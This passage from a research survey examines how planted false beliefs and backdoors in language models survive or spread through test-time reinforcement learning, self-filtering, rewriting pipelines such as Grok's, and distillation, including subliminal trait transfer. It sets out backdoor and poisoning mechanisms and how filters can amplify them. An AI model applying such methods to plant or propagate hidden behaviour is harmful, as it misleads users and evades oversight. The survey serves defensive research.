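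Wrong majorities are common on hard questions. At the start of the AIME run, they supplied 63% of the labels. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that their share rises sharply with difficulty. On a set of logic puzzles, TTRL lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%. (Their remedy, which gives more weight to answers that executed code confirms, belongs to a later section.)

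Longer training makes the problem worse. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on the majority answer worked as well as or better than training on correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and a developer without correct answers would see only the reward. Changing the settings delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the most stable settings, it came after about 1,000 steps.

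Wang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the 2025 AIME until nearly all its samples agreed. Almost none of its labels were right at any point, and its accuracy fell from under 1% to zero. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broader test, TTRL cut the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%.

He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time. They rewarded confidence rather than agreement with a vote, but the same theory covers both. In 22 cases, training only made the model surer of its original answer, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. They also trained on six problems for which the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, and the model's answers to two unrelated problems went from wrong to right. Strengthening one error does not necessarily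 damage other answers, so a developer could see overall progress while a single false belief became firmer.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The models already solved 44.5% of the problems reliably before training. They got worse at another 21.6% during training, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The harm was concentrated in the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, which got worse at 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 13.8% for a Qwen2.5 model and 0.8% for a Qwen3 model.

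These percentages may be unreliable. Lin and colleagues also give the Llama figure as 60.2%, and two of their other results for this model cannot both be true of the same measurement. They report that its overall accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but also that its average accuracy fell or stayed level in every group of problems except the newly solved ones, which made up only 0.2% of the total.

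Lin and colleagues found that on problems the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the correct-answer extinction window. It lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on harder tests. When the model got worse on a problem, it rarely recovered.

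This result limits what the worked example can predict, because some correct answers lost even after winning early votes. The researchers selected these problems because they ended badly, which makes such reversals look more common than they are. Still, training on other questions can evidently change which answer leads. This could also help dislodge a planted answer, since practice on some problems in TTRL helped with others. Such help seems more likely in mathematics, where many problems use the same methods, than for an isolated claim about a company.

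### Whether the remedies would catch a planted answer

*MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most versions of TTRL still depend on how often the model gives each answer. Several treat a weak majority as less reliable, which helps with ordinary confusion but not with a falsehood the model states consistently.

Yan and colleagues' method treats the top answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. The method also uses negative labels to discourage any answer that has less than 12.5% of the samples and that the model generates with at least average uncertainty. With 32 samples per question, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 8.4% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 2.6% for TTRL. Without the negative labels, it scored 1.2%.

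The negative labels were almost always right on AMC because rare answers to a mathematics problem are usually wrong. After a false belief is successfully planted, the rare answer may be the true one. If a model gives the planted answer 92% of the time and the true answer 3% of the time, the planted answer easily qualifies as the label. Training would also penalize the true answer if the model were less certain when giving it.

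The method can fail on ordinary questions too. On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, the same model scored 29.5% with this method and 31.6% with TTRL. Yan and colleagues think the model had too little knowledge of physics to produce clear majorities, so it received too few positive labels.

Lin and colleagues propose TTRL-Guard, a method meant to keep the correct answer from disappearing during the extinction window. It tracks how often the majority answer to each question changes. While that answer is changing often, the method reduces the reward for matching it and gives a small reward to any other answer that makes up at least a quarter of the samples. If a question was once contested but now has a strong majority, the method skips some of the updates on that question.

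The table shows the rules applied to four invented sets of 64 samples. The last column applies only if the majority answer has been changing often enough to activate the minority reward.

| Planted / true / scattered answers | TTRL's label | Label under Yan and colleagues' rule | Answer that gets TTRL-Guard's minority reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 / 3 / 3 | Planted | Planted | None |
| 32 / 26 / 6 | Planted | None | True |
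| 20 / 12 / 32 | Planted | None | None |
| 20 / 40 / 4 | True | True | Planted |

Both methods could slow the takeover in the second row, where the true answer is still a close competitor. Neither catches the confident planted answer in the first row. In the last row, TTRL-Guard would even protect a planted answer that ordinary voting would otherwise remove, because the minority reward does not depend on which answer is true.

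TTRL-Guard includes one measure against confident errors. If one answer to a question has had a strong majority from the start and has never been seriously contested, the method slightly reduces the reward for a limited number of steps. This would slightly slow the reinforcement of a planted answer, but it would affect a well-known true answer just as much. In the Llama model, TTRL-Guard cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Lin and colleagues say it works best when the model initially gets 30 to 70% of its answers right. On questions about a heavily planted false belief, the model's accuracy would be far below that range.

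Wang and colleagues propose a method that makes smaller updates when the majority is weak. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. But it deliberately addresses only errors due to limited sampling, and it treats a strong majority as more reliable. Another part of the method could preserve a planted answer. When all samples for a question agree, the method stores them, and if a different answer later wins the vote, it discards the new vote and trains the model on the stored answers again. This prevents the model from forgetting correct solutions, but it would also undo a correction if the unanimous answer was planted.

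Changing the question is more promising, since a false answer may depend on how someone asks. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TIMBRE* with models that answer questions about images. Their method asks each question with the original image and with a slightly altered one, and has the model either answer directly or reword the question first. It then combines each answer's shares across these versions using a weighted harmonic mean, which penalises an answer with little support in any one version.

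Suppose a false answer gets 65% of the samples with the original wording and 15% after rewording, while the true answer gets 35% and 40%. Pooling the samples favours the false answer, by 40% to 37.5%. With equal weights, the harmonic mean is about 24% for the false answer and 37% for the true one, so the true answer becomes the label. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the method beat an earlier one that uses a single version of each question.

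This method could catch a planted claim that a model has learned only in a few fixed phrasings. It would not catch the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues planted with varied documents, which held up across indirect tasks and even in other languages. The method also gives less weight to a type of change if it greatly alters the model's confidence in the chosen label. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that such a shift can happen because the change obscured useful evidence or because it corrected a mistake. If rewording weakened a planted answer without overturning it, the method would give reworded questions less weight in the next round.

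## Models that filter or rewrite their own training text

A model can choose which claims or documents to use in later training, or rewrite the text first. This could remove planted falsehoods, because a model that has trained on many pages about a subject may recognise that one of them is wrong. But if the model learned most of what it knows about the subject from planted pages, it may discard the correct ones.

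### Filtering by a model's internal judgment

The best evidence for self-filtering comes from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which tested what kind of training text makes chat models state fewer falsehoods. It used three models with about 7 billion parameters each, from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2 families. The models wrote about people, the plots of books and films, and medical terms.

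For each subject, the researchers took text from Wikipedia and ten descriptions written by the model itself. Another model split the text into single claims, such as a person's place of birth. A filter removed the claims it classed as wrong, and a language model joined the rest into new training text. If no claims were left, the training text was a refusal to answer.

The researchers compared two filters. The external one kept a claim if a separate program found support for it in the Wikipedia article. The internal one was a probe that predicted from the model's internal activity whether a claim was supported. The researchers kept the same number of claims in each version of the training text so that length would not distort the comparison. After fine-tuning, they asked the models about new subjects and checked the answers against Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of the Mistral model's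 claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Training text | People | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 34.4 | 56.8 |
| Wikipedia text, filtered by the probe | 66.9 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Model's own text, claims kept at random | 53.4 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| Model's own text, filtered against Wikipedia | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
| Model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

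All three models were most accurate on every kind of subject after training on their own text filtered by the probe. Their accuracy was 12 to 37 percentage points higher than after training on Wikipedia text. It was also 0.1 to 7.9 points higher than after training on their own text filtered against Wikipedia, even though filtering against Wikipedia left fewer errors in the training text.

Much of the improvement over the original models came from shorter and more cautious answers. The Mistral model's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and it refused 29% of the requests, up from 1%. Even training on claims kept at random raised its accuracy on people from 29.6% to 53.4%. But after training on Wikipedia text, its biographies were just as short and it refused almost as often, so brevity and caution do not explain why its own filtered text worked better than the Wikipedia text.

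The researchers attribute this to familiarity. Suppose a model has learned nothing about a minor painter. Fine-tuning it on a true biography of the painter teaches it some facts, but also trains it to write confident details about people it does not know. It is then more likely to invent something when a user asks about another obscure painter. Training on claims that the model already treats as true avoids this.

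Two results support this explanation. The probe's advantage over the external filter was generally largest for subjects that rarely appear in a public collection of web text. Filtering the Wikipedia text with the probe also made the models 6 to 30 points more accurate, even though it removed true claims. In one case, the probe rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies. A filter can therefore reduce false statements without being good at recognising true ones.

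The probe also depended on outside information. The researchers trained it on the external filter's labels for 250 people, 151 plots and 199 medical terms, so it learned from Wikipedia what the model's activity looks like when a claim is supported. Because these subjects did not overlap with the others, the labels could not correct the model's errors about any particular person or term.

This matters for planted beliefs, which the study did not test. Its models mostly made ordinary errors, many of them probably guesses, and a probe can detect a guess if the model has no firm answer, but a planted belief can be a firm answer. The probes that Slocum and colleagues trained on unrelated subjects labelled most planted claims as true, and the study's probe could easily do the same. If a campaign repeats a false claim about an obscure company on hundreds of pages while the truth appears on only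 two or three, the false claim will also be more familiar, and a filter that selects for familiarity would keep it instead of the truth.

A model can also learn to check itself without a probe. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to answer a question, ask and answer a second question that tests the first answer, and judge whether the two agree. The model then either gives its answer or declines. This cut the rate of false answers by 9.7 to 53.3%, while recall, a measure of how many correct answers the model gives, fell by only 0.4 to 5.7%. The researchers left false first answers out of the training objective so that the models would not learn them. This requires knowing which answers are false. The check would probably miss a planted belief that had also changed the answer to the second question, like the false areas that the poisoned model gave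 for Texas and California.

### A finished model as judge and rewriter

In January 2026, researchers at Meta proposed bringing a finished model into the pretraining of its successor, a method they call self-improving pretraining. As *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* argues, a finished model has already learned from the whole training collection and from post-training, so it can apply all of this to a single document. The full method has four steps:

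1. A program splits a document into an opening and the next 128 tokens.
2. The finished model rewrites those 128 tokens, and the model in training writes up to 16 continuations of its own.
3. The finished model judges the original text, the rewrite and the new continuations for quality, safety or factual accuracy.
4. Training makes the best version more likely and the worst less likely.

In the safety experiments, the judge mostly chose the original or rewritten text at first, then chose the model's own continuations more often as the model improved. When the researchers removed the judge and trained the model on one of its own continuations each time, it ended up producing meaningless strings of words and symbols.

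To improve factual accuracy, the researchers left out the rewriter and had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judge 16 continuations of each opening. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already been through ordinary pretraining. Its average score on a set of factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after ordinary further training on the same collection.

The average may overstate the gain in accuracy, because GPT-OSS-120B also graded most of the tests. On ordinary web text, where it used the same grading instructions as in training, the score rose from 36.6 to 63.5. On the two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, the test about popular misconceptions, scores rose from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5. These smaller gains are better evidence that the model became more accurate, because multiple-choice tests need no judge and so the gains cannot come from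 writing in a way that GPT-OSS-120B favours.

The grading instructions would also give planted text an advantage. Under them, the judge must assume that the document's original continuation is accurate and use it as the main reference, along with general knowledge. If that continuation contains a planted claim and the model in training writes the truth, its answer contradicts the main reference. A judge without the planted belief might still accept the true answer, since the instructions do not cover conflicts between the document and general knowledge. A judge with the planted belief would see no conflict, because the document and its own knowledge would both support the false claim.

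The rewriter would not necessarily help either. The researchers used it only in the safety experiments, where they rewarded it for copying safe text exactly and for changing unsafe text. It learned to reproduce safe passages almost word for word. A politely worded falsehood about a company contains nothing unsafe, so the rewriter would probably copy it.

The experiments also covered only one generation, so none of the trained models judged text for a successor. The researchers expect the finished model to come from an earlier round of the same process, but they used existing models from Meta and OpenAI as judges. The results therefore show that a strong model can improve a weaker one, but not what happens to the judge's errors after several rounds.

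In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a student model learns from a teacher whose parameters are a running average of the student's own. The teacher writes and checks the problems and guides the student's answers, so any improvement in the student gradually reaches the teacher and affects the next round of data. The paper argues that averaging over many training steps passes only lasting improvements to the teacher. This should protect against errors that come and go during training, but it would not remove a belief that the model held from the start, because that belief would be in the average from the first step.

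### The plan to rewrite human knowledge with Grok

The best-known public proposal of this kind came from Elon Musk in June 2025. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, he planned to use Grok, the language model of his company xAI, to rewrite that corpus, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then to retrain Grok on the result. He said that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". He also asked users of his social network X for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training.

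Musk later described the procedure on a podcast. Grok would take a web page, book or other document, identify what was true, partly true, false or missing, and write a corrected version, according to Telecom Live's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*. This would use a lot of computing power for each page. The procedure applies Meta's idea to facts rather than safety, and to whole documents rather than short passages.

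The first visible result was Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025. Musk said Grok had gone through the top million Wikipedia articles, researched each subject on the rest of the web, and corrected and expanded the articles. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, counted 885,279 articles and found many almost identical to Wikipedia's. Where the text differed, the new material often had no source, cited a source that did not support it, or was misleading.

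For example, Grok added to the article on the Canadian singer Feist that her father died in May 2021. It cited a list of rock songs from 2017, when he was still alive, that did not mention him. The article titled "Monday" matched 96% of Wikipedia's text but had none of its 22 references. Without references, neither a reader nor a later model can easily trace a claim to its origin. Tuquero picked examples rather than measuring an error rate, so the review does not show whether Grok removed more errors than it added. A year after the launch, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) still reported many errors, but also reported that Grok was good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet.

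Grokipedia stalled for several months between these two reviews. In August, *Grokipedia ne répond plus* (Guyot, 2026) reported that no article seemed to have changed since 24 April and that suggested corrections were piling up without review. Grokipedia was accepting edits again by 1 October, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026).

There is no known public report that xAI has retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus. In early December 2026, the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported that the next major model, Grok 5, was still unreleased and that Musk planned to train it on 25 years of engineering data from SpaceX (*Grok 5，究竟能有多强？*, 2026). The article did not mention rewritten text. Grokipedia therefore gives some idea of how well Grok rewrites articles, but not of what a model would learn from the rewritten versions.

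A rewriting model can also introduce a bias through its instructions, even if nobody poisoned its training data. In February 2025, The Decoder reports, an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions so that it ignored sources describing Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. The company called the change unauthorised and reversed it. If Grok had been rewriting training data at the time, the bias would have remained in the rewritten text after the instructions were corrected.

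### How a biased filter changes the mix

An example shows how quickly a filter could amplify a planted claim. Suppose 1,000 documents discuss a subject and 100 of them repeat the claim. A model that believes the claim keeps 90% of the false documents and 30% of the true ones. A clean judge, which doesn't believe the claim, keeps 30% of the false documents and 90% of the true ones. The table shows how many documents remain after each pass.

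| Passes | False / true documents, planted belief | False share | False / true documents, clean judge | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 / 900 | 10% | 100 / 900 | 10% |
| 1 | 90 / 270 | 25% | 30 / 810 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 81 / 81 | 50% | 9 / 729 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 73 / 24 | 75% | 3 / 656 | 0.4% |

If a filter keeps a share a of the false documents and a share b of the true ones, the odds that a remaining document is false after n passes are

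starting odds × (a / b)ⁿ.

Here a/b is 3, so the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, 9:9 and 27:9. The clean judge divides the odds by three on each pass. Only the ratio matters, so a filter that discards most documents but treats both kinds alike leaves the false share at 10%. A slight bias has the same effect but takes more passes. With keep rates of 60% and 50%, the false share is 16% after three passes and reaches one half after about twelve.

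The example assumes that the model judges every document afresh on each pass. If it always gives the same verdict on the same document, a second pass removes nothing and the false share stays at 25%. The share keeps rising only if the verdicts vary between passes or something else changes, for instance if the model retrains on the first selection and becomes more biased. Developers may also start each round from the full collection, in which case the false share depends only on the model used in the latest round, not on the number of earlier rounds.

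Unlike filtering, rewriting can turn a true document into a false one. Suppose the biased model changes 20% of the true documents to fit the planted claim and corrects 2% of the false ones. The false share then rises from 10% to 28%, 42% and 53% over three rounds, with all 1,000 documents still in the collection. Even if every document were true at the start, 20% would be false after one round, whereas a filter cannot add a claim that no document contains. Model-written text can also carry traits unrelated to its claims, as the next section explains.

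All these rates are invented. No known study has measured how often a model with a planted belief keeps documents for and against it, but two earlier results suggest that the bias could be real. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on documents about a false claim rated such documents as more realistic than the original model did. The preferences that Graf and colleagues planted give a rough idea of how large the bias could be, assuming that a filter uses such a preference to choose between two otherwise equal pages.

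With 0.1% of the training tokens planted, their smallest model (65 million parameters) preferred the planted side on 73.9% of the test questions before fine-tuning and 63.9% afterwards. As a filter, it would favour the planted side by odds of about 2.8 to 1 before fine-tuning and 1.8 to 1 afterwards. For clean models of the same size, the odds would be about 1.2 to 1 before and 1.3 to 1 afterwards. The ratio of 3 in the example is therefore close to the strongest effect they measured, which was in the smallest model before fine-tuning. In their largest model, fine-tuning removed most of the planted shift, so a filter based on it would behave almost like one based on a clean model.

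These were preferences between companies, which can't be true or false. A firmly planted factual belief could bias a filter much more than these preferences did, while a weak one could have almost no effect. The effect also depends on what the filter is judging. Many pipelines grade writing quality or educational value, and a model might give two equally well-written documents the same grade even if it believes only one of them.

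### What quality classifiers catch

Quality classifiers can remove crude poison. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted passages that taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, although the two never appeared together in the training text. They wanted dataset owners to be able to find out whether someone had trained a model on their data. The attack worked even when the planted passages made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. But a quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every planted passage as low quality, so a developer could have used it to remove them all.

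The passages were easy to spot because they consisted mostly of unrelated words and fragments. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise them and expect that later versions could be harder to detect. They did not report how much ordinary text the classifier would have rejected along with the poison. A planted claim in fluent prose is much harder to spot. The planted comments that Graf and colleagues tested passed ordinary filters nearly as often as real comments did.

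Fluent writing can even help a document pass a filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested three classifiers that rate web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They instructed a language model to reword 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 for one classifier and from about 1.2 to 1.6 for the other two.

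At a cut-off score of 3, 5 to 7% of the pages passed only after rewording, depending on the classifier. The effect appeared in all 26 subject areas tested with one of the classifiers, from science to books and literature. These figures are approximate because the rewording model may have changed some content despite its instructions. Still, the classifiers evidently give higher scores for an encyclopedic style as well as for educational content, and a false page can be written in that style.

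Part of the problem comes from the larger language models whose grades train these classifiers. Three people each graded the same 100 documents using the same criteria as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had chosen documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewording, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages. But it shows that a classifier can inherit a bias from the model whose grades trained it. If that model also held a planted belief, the classifier might inherit a preference for that belief too, although the classifier's small size and focus on style would probably weaken the effect.

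These results suggest that rewriting and filtering could reinforce each other. Graf and colleagues found that a rewrite often keeps a planted claim. The rewrite's new style can also raise the page's score in the next filter. This would favour false pages if the model rewrote the pages it believed and left the others in their original, less polished form, but not if the developer rewrote everything in the same way.

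Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that selecting fine-tuning data for quality removes much openly harmful text, but that some highly rated examples still weaken a model's safety training.

### Repeated filtering without a planted belief

*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) is the closest experiment with repeated self-filtering, though it trained models to match images with captions. In one version, each model filtered the full collection, and the next model trained from scratch on what the previous one had kept. The second model did better than the first, and performance continued to improve with further rounds.

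In the main version, a single model repeatedly updated its selection of training data as it trained. A new model trained from scratch on the final selection did about as well as one trained on data chosen by a well-known OpenAI model. The self-filtering model reached that level without extra data or an existing model. Repeated self-filtering therefore does not always make errors worse, even when a model starts with little knowledge.

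However, most bad examples in such collections are probably captions that fail to match their images in many different ways. A model can learn the usual connection between pictures and words from the good examples and then reject the mismatches. Nobody had planted a consistent false connection, such as one company's logo with another company's name. In Krestnikov's experiments, models learned to prefer correct answers to scattered errors but not to most errors that followed a single rule, so there is reason to expect that a model would be worse at rejecting examples planted this way.

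No known experiment has added a planted belief to this kind of repeated self-filtering, with either images or text.

A first step would be to measure how much the planted belief biases the filter, which requires no retraining. A researcher could write pairs of documents that differ only in whether they state the planted claim or the truth, have a poisoned model and a clean one grade both, and compare how often each model keeps each version. To find out whether the bias grows, the researcher would have to train a second model on the documents the poisoned model kept and measure the rates again, once with the original documents and once with rewritten ones.

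## What a poisoned model passes on through the text it writes

A model that writes training text may pass a planted belief on to any model trained on that text. Researchers usually study this as distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's output. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, poisoned teachers write almost clean text and their students pick up nothing, while in others a student acquires a teacher's trait from text with no visible connection to it.

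### How planted content thins out

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) poisoned models with slanted content or backdoors and then had them answer ordinary questions. The attacks worked well when tested directly, but less than 0.1% of the text the models wrote in response to those questions contained the planted content.

The researchers' explanation is that ordinary questions rarely concern the planted subject. A model trained to praise a certain politician does so only when someone brings him up. In about 4.3 million questions from three public datasets used to train assistants, the share related to a planted subject ranged from 0.00% to 0.24%, depending on the subject and the dataset. Planting more text does not make the subject come up more often, because the attacker does not choose the questions. Even a poisoning rate of 40% would only make the model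 give the planted answer more reliably when the subject came up.

Liang and colleagues conclude that such text is unlikely to affect the next model, but that may be too optimistic for planted beliefs. Suppose a developer collects ten million answers from the poisoned model, 0.1% of the questions concern the planted subject, and the model gives the false answer to 90% of those. The new data then contain 9,000 false answers on the subject and only 1,000 true ones, even though the false answers make up just 0.09% of the total. If the next model learns little about the subject from elsewhere, it could easily learn the false version.

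Backdoors weaken more when passed on through text, because ordinary questions almost never contain the trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six Llama 2 models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests, one of them modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, and trained a clean Llama 2 student to imitate each one on a public set of ordinary instructions. On 300 harmful requests with the trigger present, most teachers complied about 20% of the time, though one reached 93%. No student exceeded 5.7%. Without the trigger, the students complied 1.3 to 4.3% of the time, so the trigger added three percentage points at most. The students had almost no examples from which to learn the backdoors, because the triggers appeared in no more than about 1% of the instructions.

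Both papers also present poison that does spread through a model's output, so the low rates apply only to attacks that were not designed to spread this way.

### When the prompts touch the planted subject

A student model can pick up a teacher's planted bias very efficiently if the developer's prompts bring it out. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, added 25 biased examples to a teacher's fine-tuning data, or 0.25% of the total. The biases they tested included advertisements inserted into summaries of product reviews. When the attack targeted a single kind of task, the teacher gave biased answers on that task 69.4% of the time, and a student trained on its answers did so 76.9% of the time.

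Only one in 400 of the teacher's training examples was biased, but most of the answers it wrote for the targeted task were biased. In another version of the attack, which targeted many tasks at once, the student showed the bias about 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher on tasks that neither had trained on.

Whether a planted false belief appears in the text a model writes therefore depends largely on the developer's choice of prompts. A model that is wrong about the size of a state may never mention that state in solutions to mathematics problems, but it eventually will if it writes textbook chapters on every subject or rewrites a whole corpus.

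### Traits in unrelated text

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025) that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. They prompted a teacher model to prefer owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. This student model named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than it had before fine-tuning.

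The same thing happened with other animals, trees and misaligned behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also happened when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. Neither language models used as classifiers nor the researchers, who read many examples themselves, reliably detected the trait in the data.

Later experiments show how strong the effect can be. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher prompted to love cats. In the most favourable setup, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, altered teachers to comply with harmful requests, then trained students on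 harmless data only. Llama 2 students took on about 25 to 32% of the unwanted behaviour, and Qwen2.5 students took on up to 61%.

Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. They prove that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, provided that both started from the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix J describe how each parameter affects the output on a given prompt. If Δ is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces this difference changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

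Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The prompt may concern numbers and the trait owls, but the same parameters affect both, so imitating the numbers also moves the student some way towards the preference. If the student started from different parameters, its J would describe a different network and the result would no longer hold.

The formula also suggests why most backdoors don't pass from teacher to student. Without the trigger, a backdoored teacher's output is almost the same as a clean model's, so JΔ is close to zero and the student has little to imitate. But the theorem covers only a single small training step and does not predict how visible the trait will be after full training.

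Steering a model means adding a fixed direction to its internal activity, which can give it a trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that student models trained on a steered teacher's output learned the same direction, even when the trait did not appear in their answers.

That account probably does not cover everything that can pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%. The best single direction the researchers could find for the task reached only 48.8%.

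None of these studies tested a false factual claim. A preference for owls can affect a model's output on many prompts, while a false belief about one mountain's height may affect very few. If so, an isolated belief would behave more like a backdoor than a preference.

### Sampled text and output probabilities

A student model can train on the text a teacher model wrote, or it can train to match the probabilities the teacher assigned to the possible next tokens. If a hidden trait raises the probability of some token from 1% to 2%, the probabilities show the change immediately, while in sampled text the token appears on average one extra time in a hundred samples.

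Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained some teachers on questions from the science test GPQA or from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They gave others a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a trigger. Each student trained on 3,000 examples, either number sequences or answers to ordinary questions. Students that learned from probabilities were trained to match the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens at each position.

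The table shows percentages averaged over four student models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The last column also averages over four triggers, with one answer per test prompt.

| Training of the student | GPQA accuracy | ARC-Challenge accuracy | Refusals with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 72.7 | 2.2 |
| Numbers, sampled text | 29.4 | 75.1 | 2.1 |
| Numbers, probabilities | 28.2 | 74.7 | 9.9 |
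| Ordinary answers, sampled text | 31.1 | 75.9 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary answers, probabilities | 31.1 | 75.2 | 31.0 |

Both methods passed on knowledge from the tests, but only training on probabilities passed on the backdoor. Across both kinds of data, students trained on sampled text refused 1.72% of the prompts containing a trigger, slightly less than untrained models, while those trained on probabilities refused 20.47%. The highest refusal rate, 85.5%, came from a type of trigger that De Muri and colleagues designed to survive distillation. With the three more conventional triggers, students trained on the probabilities of ordinary answers still refused about 22% of the time.

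The test results should be read with some caution because Mansurov and colleagues ran most setups only once. They compared the smallest student with one whose teacher had not been trained on the test. On GPQA, number sequences from the ordinary teacher raised the student's accuracy from 26.3% to 28.3%, while those from the test-trained teacher raised it to 29.8%. Their version of GPQA has 198 questions, so the gap is three questions. The gap was much larger on ARC-Challenge, where the student scored 47.4% with the ordinary teacher and 56.3% with the test-trained one. Some of that gap may reflect practice with multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of science.

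Another odd result is that backdoors passed through the probabilities here, although De Muri and colleagues found almost no transfer of conventional backdoors with the same method. The planted behaviour may explain the difference. An assistant has already learned to refuse some requests, so it may be easy to make it refuse more, whereas complying with harmful requests goes against its safety training.

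Sampled text can carry a backdoor too if there is enough of it. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, which they did 95.5% of the time. They had the teachers write number sequences and kept the half most characteristic of each teacher. Students trained on the probabilities for 90,000 of these sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with such a name and on none of the others. The rate ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three students.

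With sampled text, a student needed about 3.4 million examples before it first showed the behaviour. The rate reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. Mansurov and colleagues' students saw about a thousandth as many examples, so their result does not show that sampled text is safe in large amounts. Developers may generate hundreds of millions of examples, as the K2 Team did with mathematics problems.

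How the student trains on the data also matters. Many researchers save computing power by training only a small adapter and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and concluded that it was a side effect of a common type of adapter. Similarly, when Feng and colleagues used their 25,800 sequences, the student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its parameters trained did so only 3% of the time.

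But they also found that more distinct examples strengthened the effect, and that training all the parameters required orders of magnitude more distinct examples than training a small adapter. They suspect that small adapters and large datasets both push training towards simple solutions, such as adopting the teacher's trait. If they are right, full fine-tuning offers less protection in a large training run than in a small experiment.

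### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano passed a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model. Dubiński and colleagues found that the letter-counting skill did not pass from a Qwen teacher to an NVIDIA Nemotron student.

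Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined which part of the shared history matters. They used small models of 160 million parameters that differed only in their random starting parameters, the order of their training data, or both. The students trained on number sequences from a teacher that favoured one animal. A run counts as a success in the table if the student gave that animal a higher probability than every comparison student.

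| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
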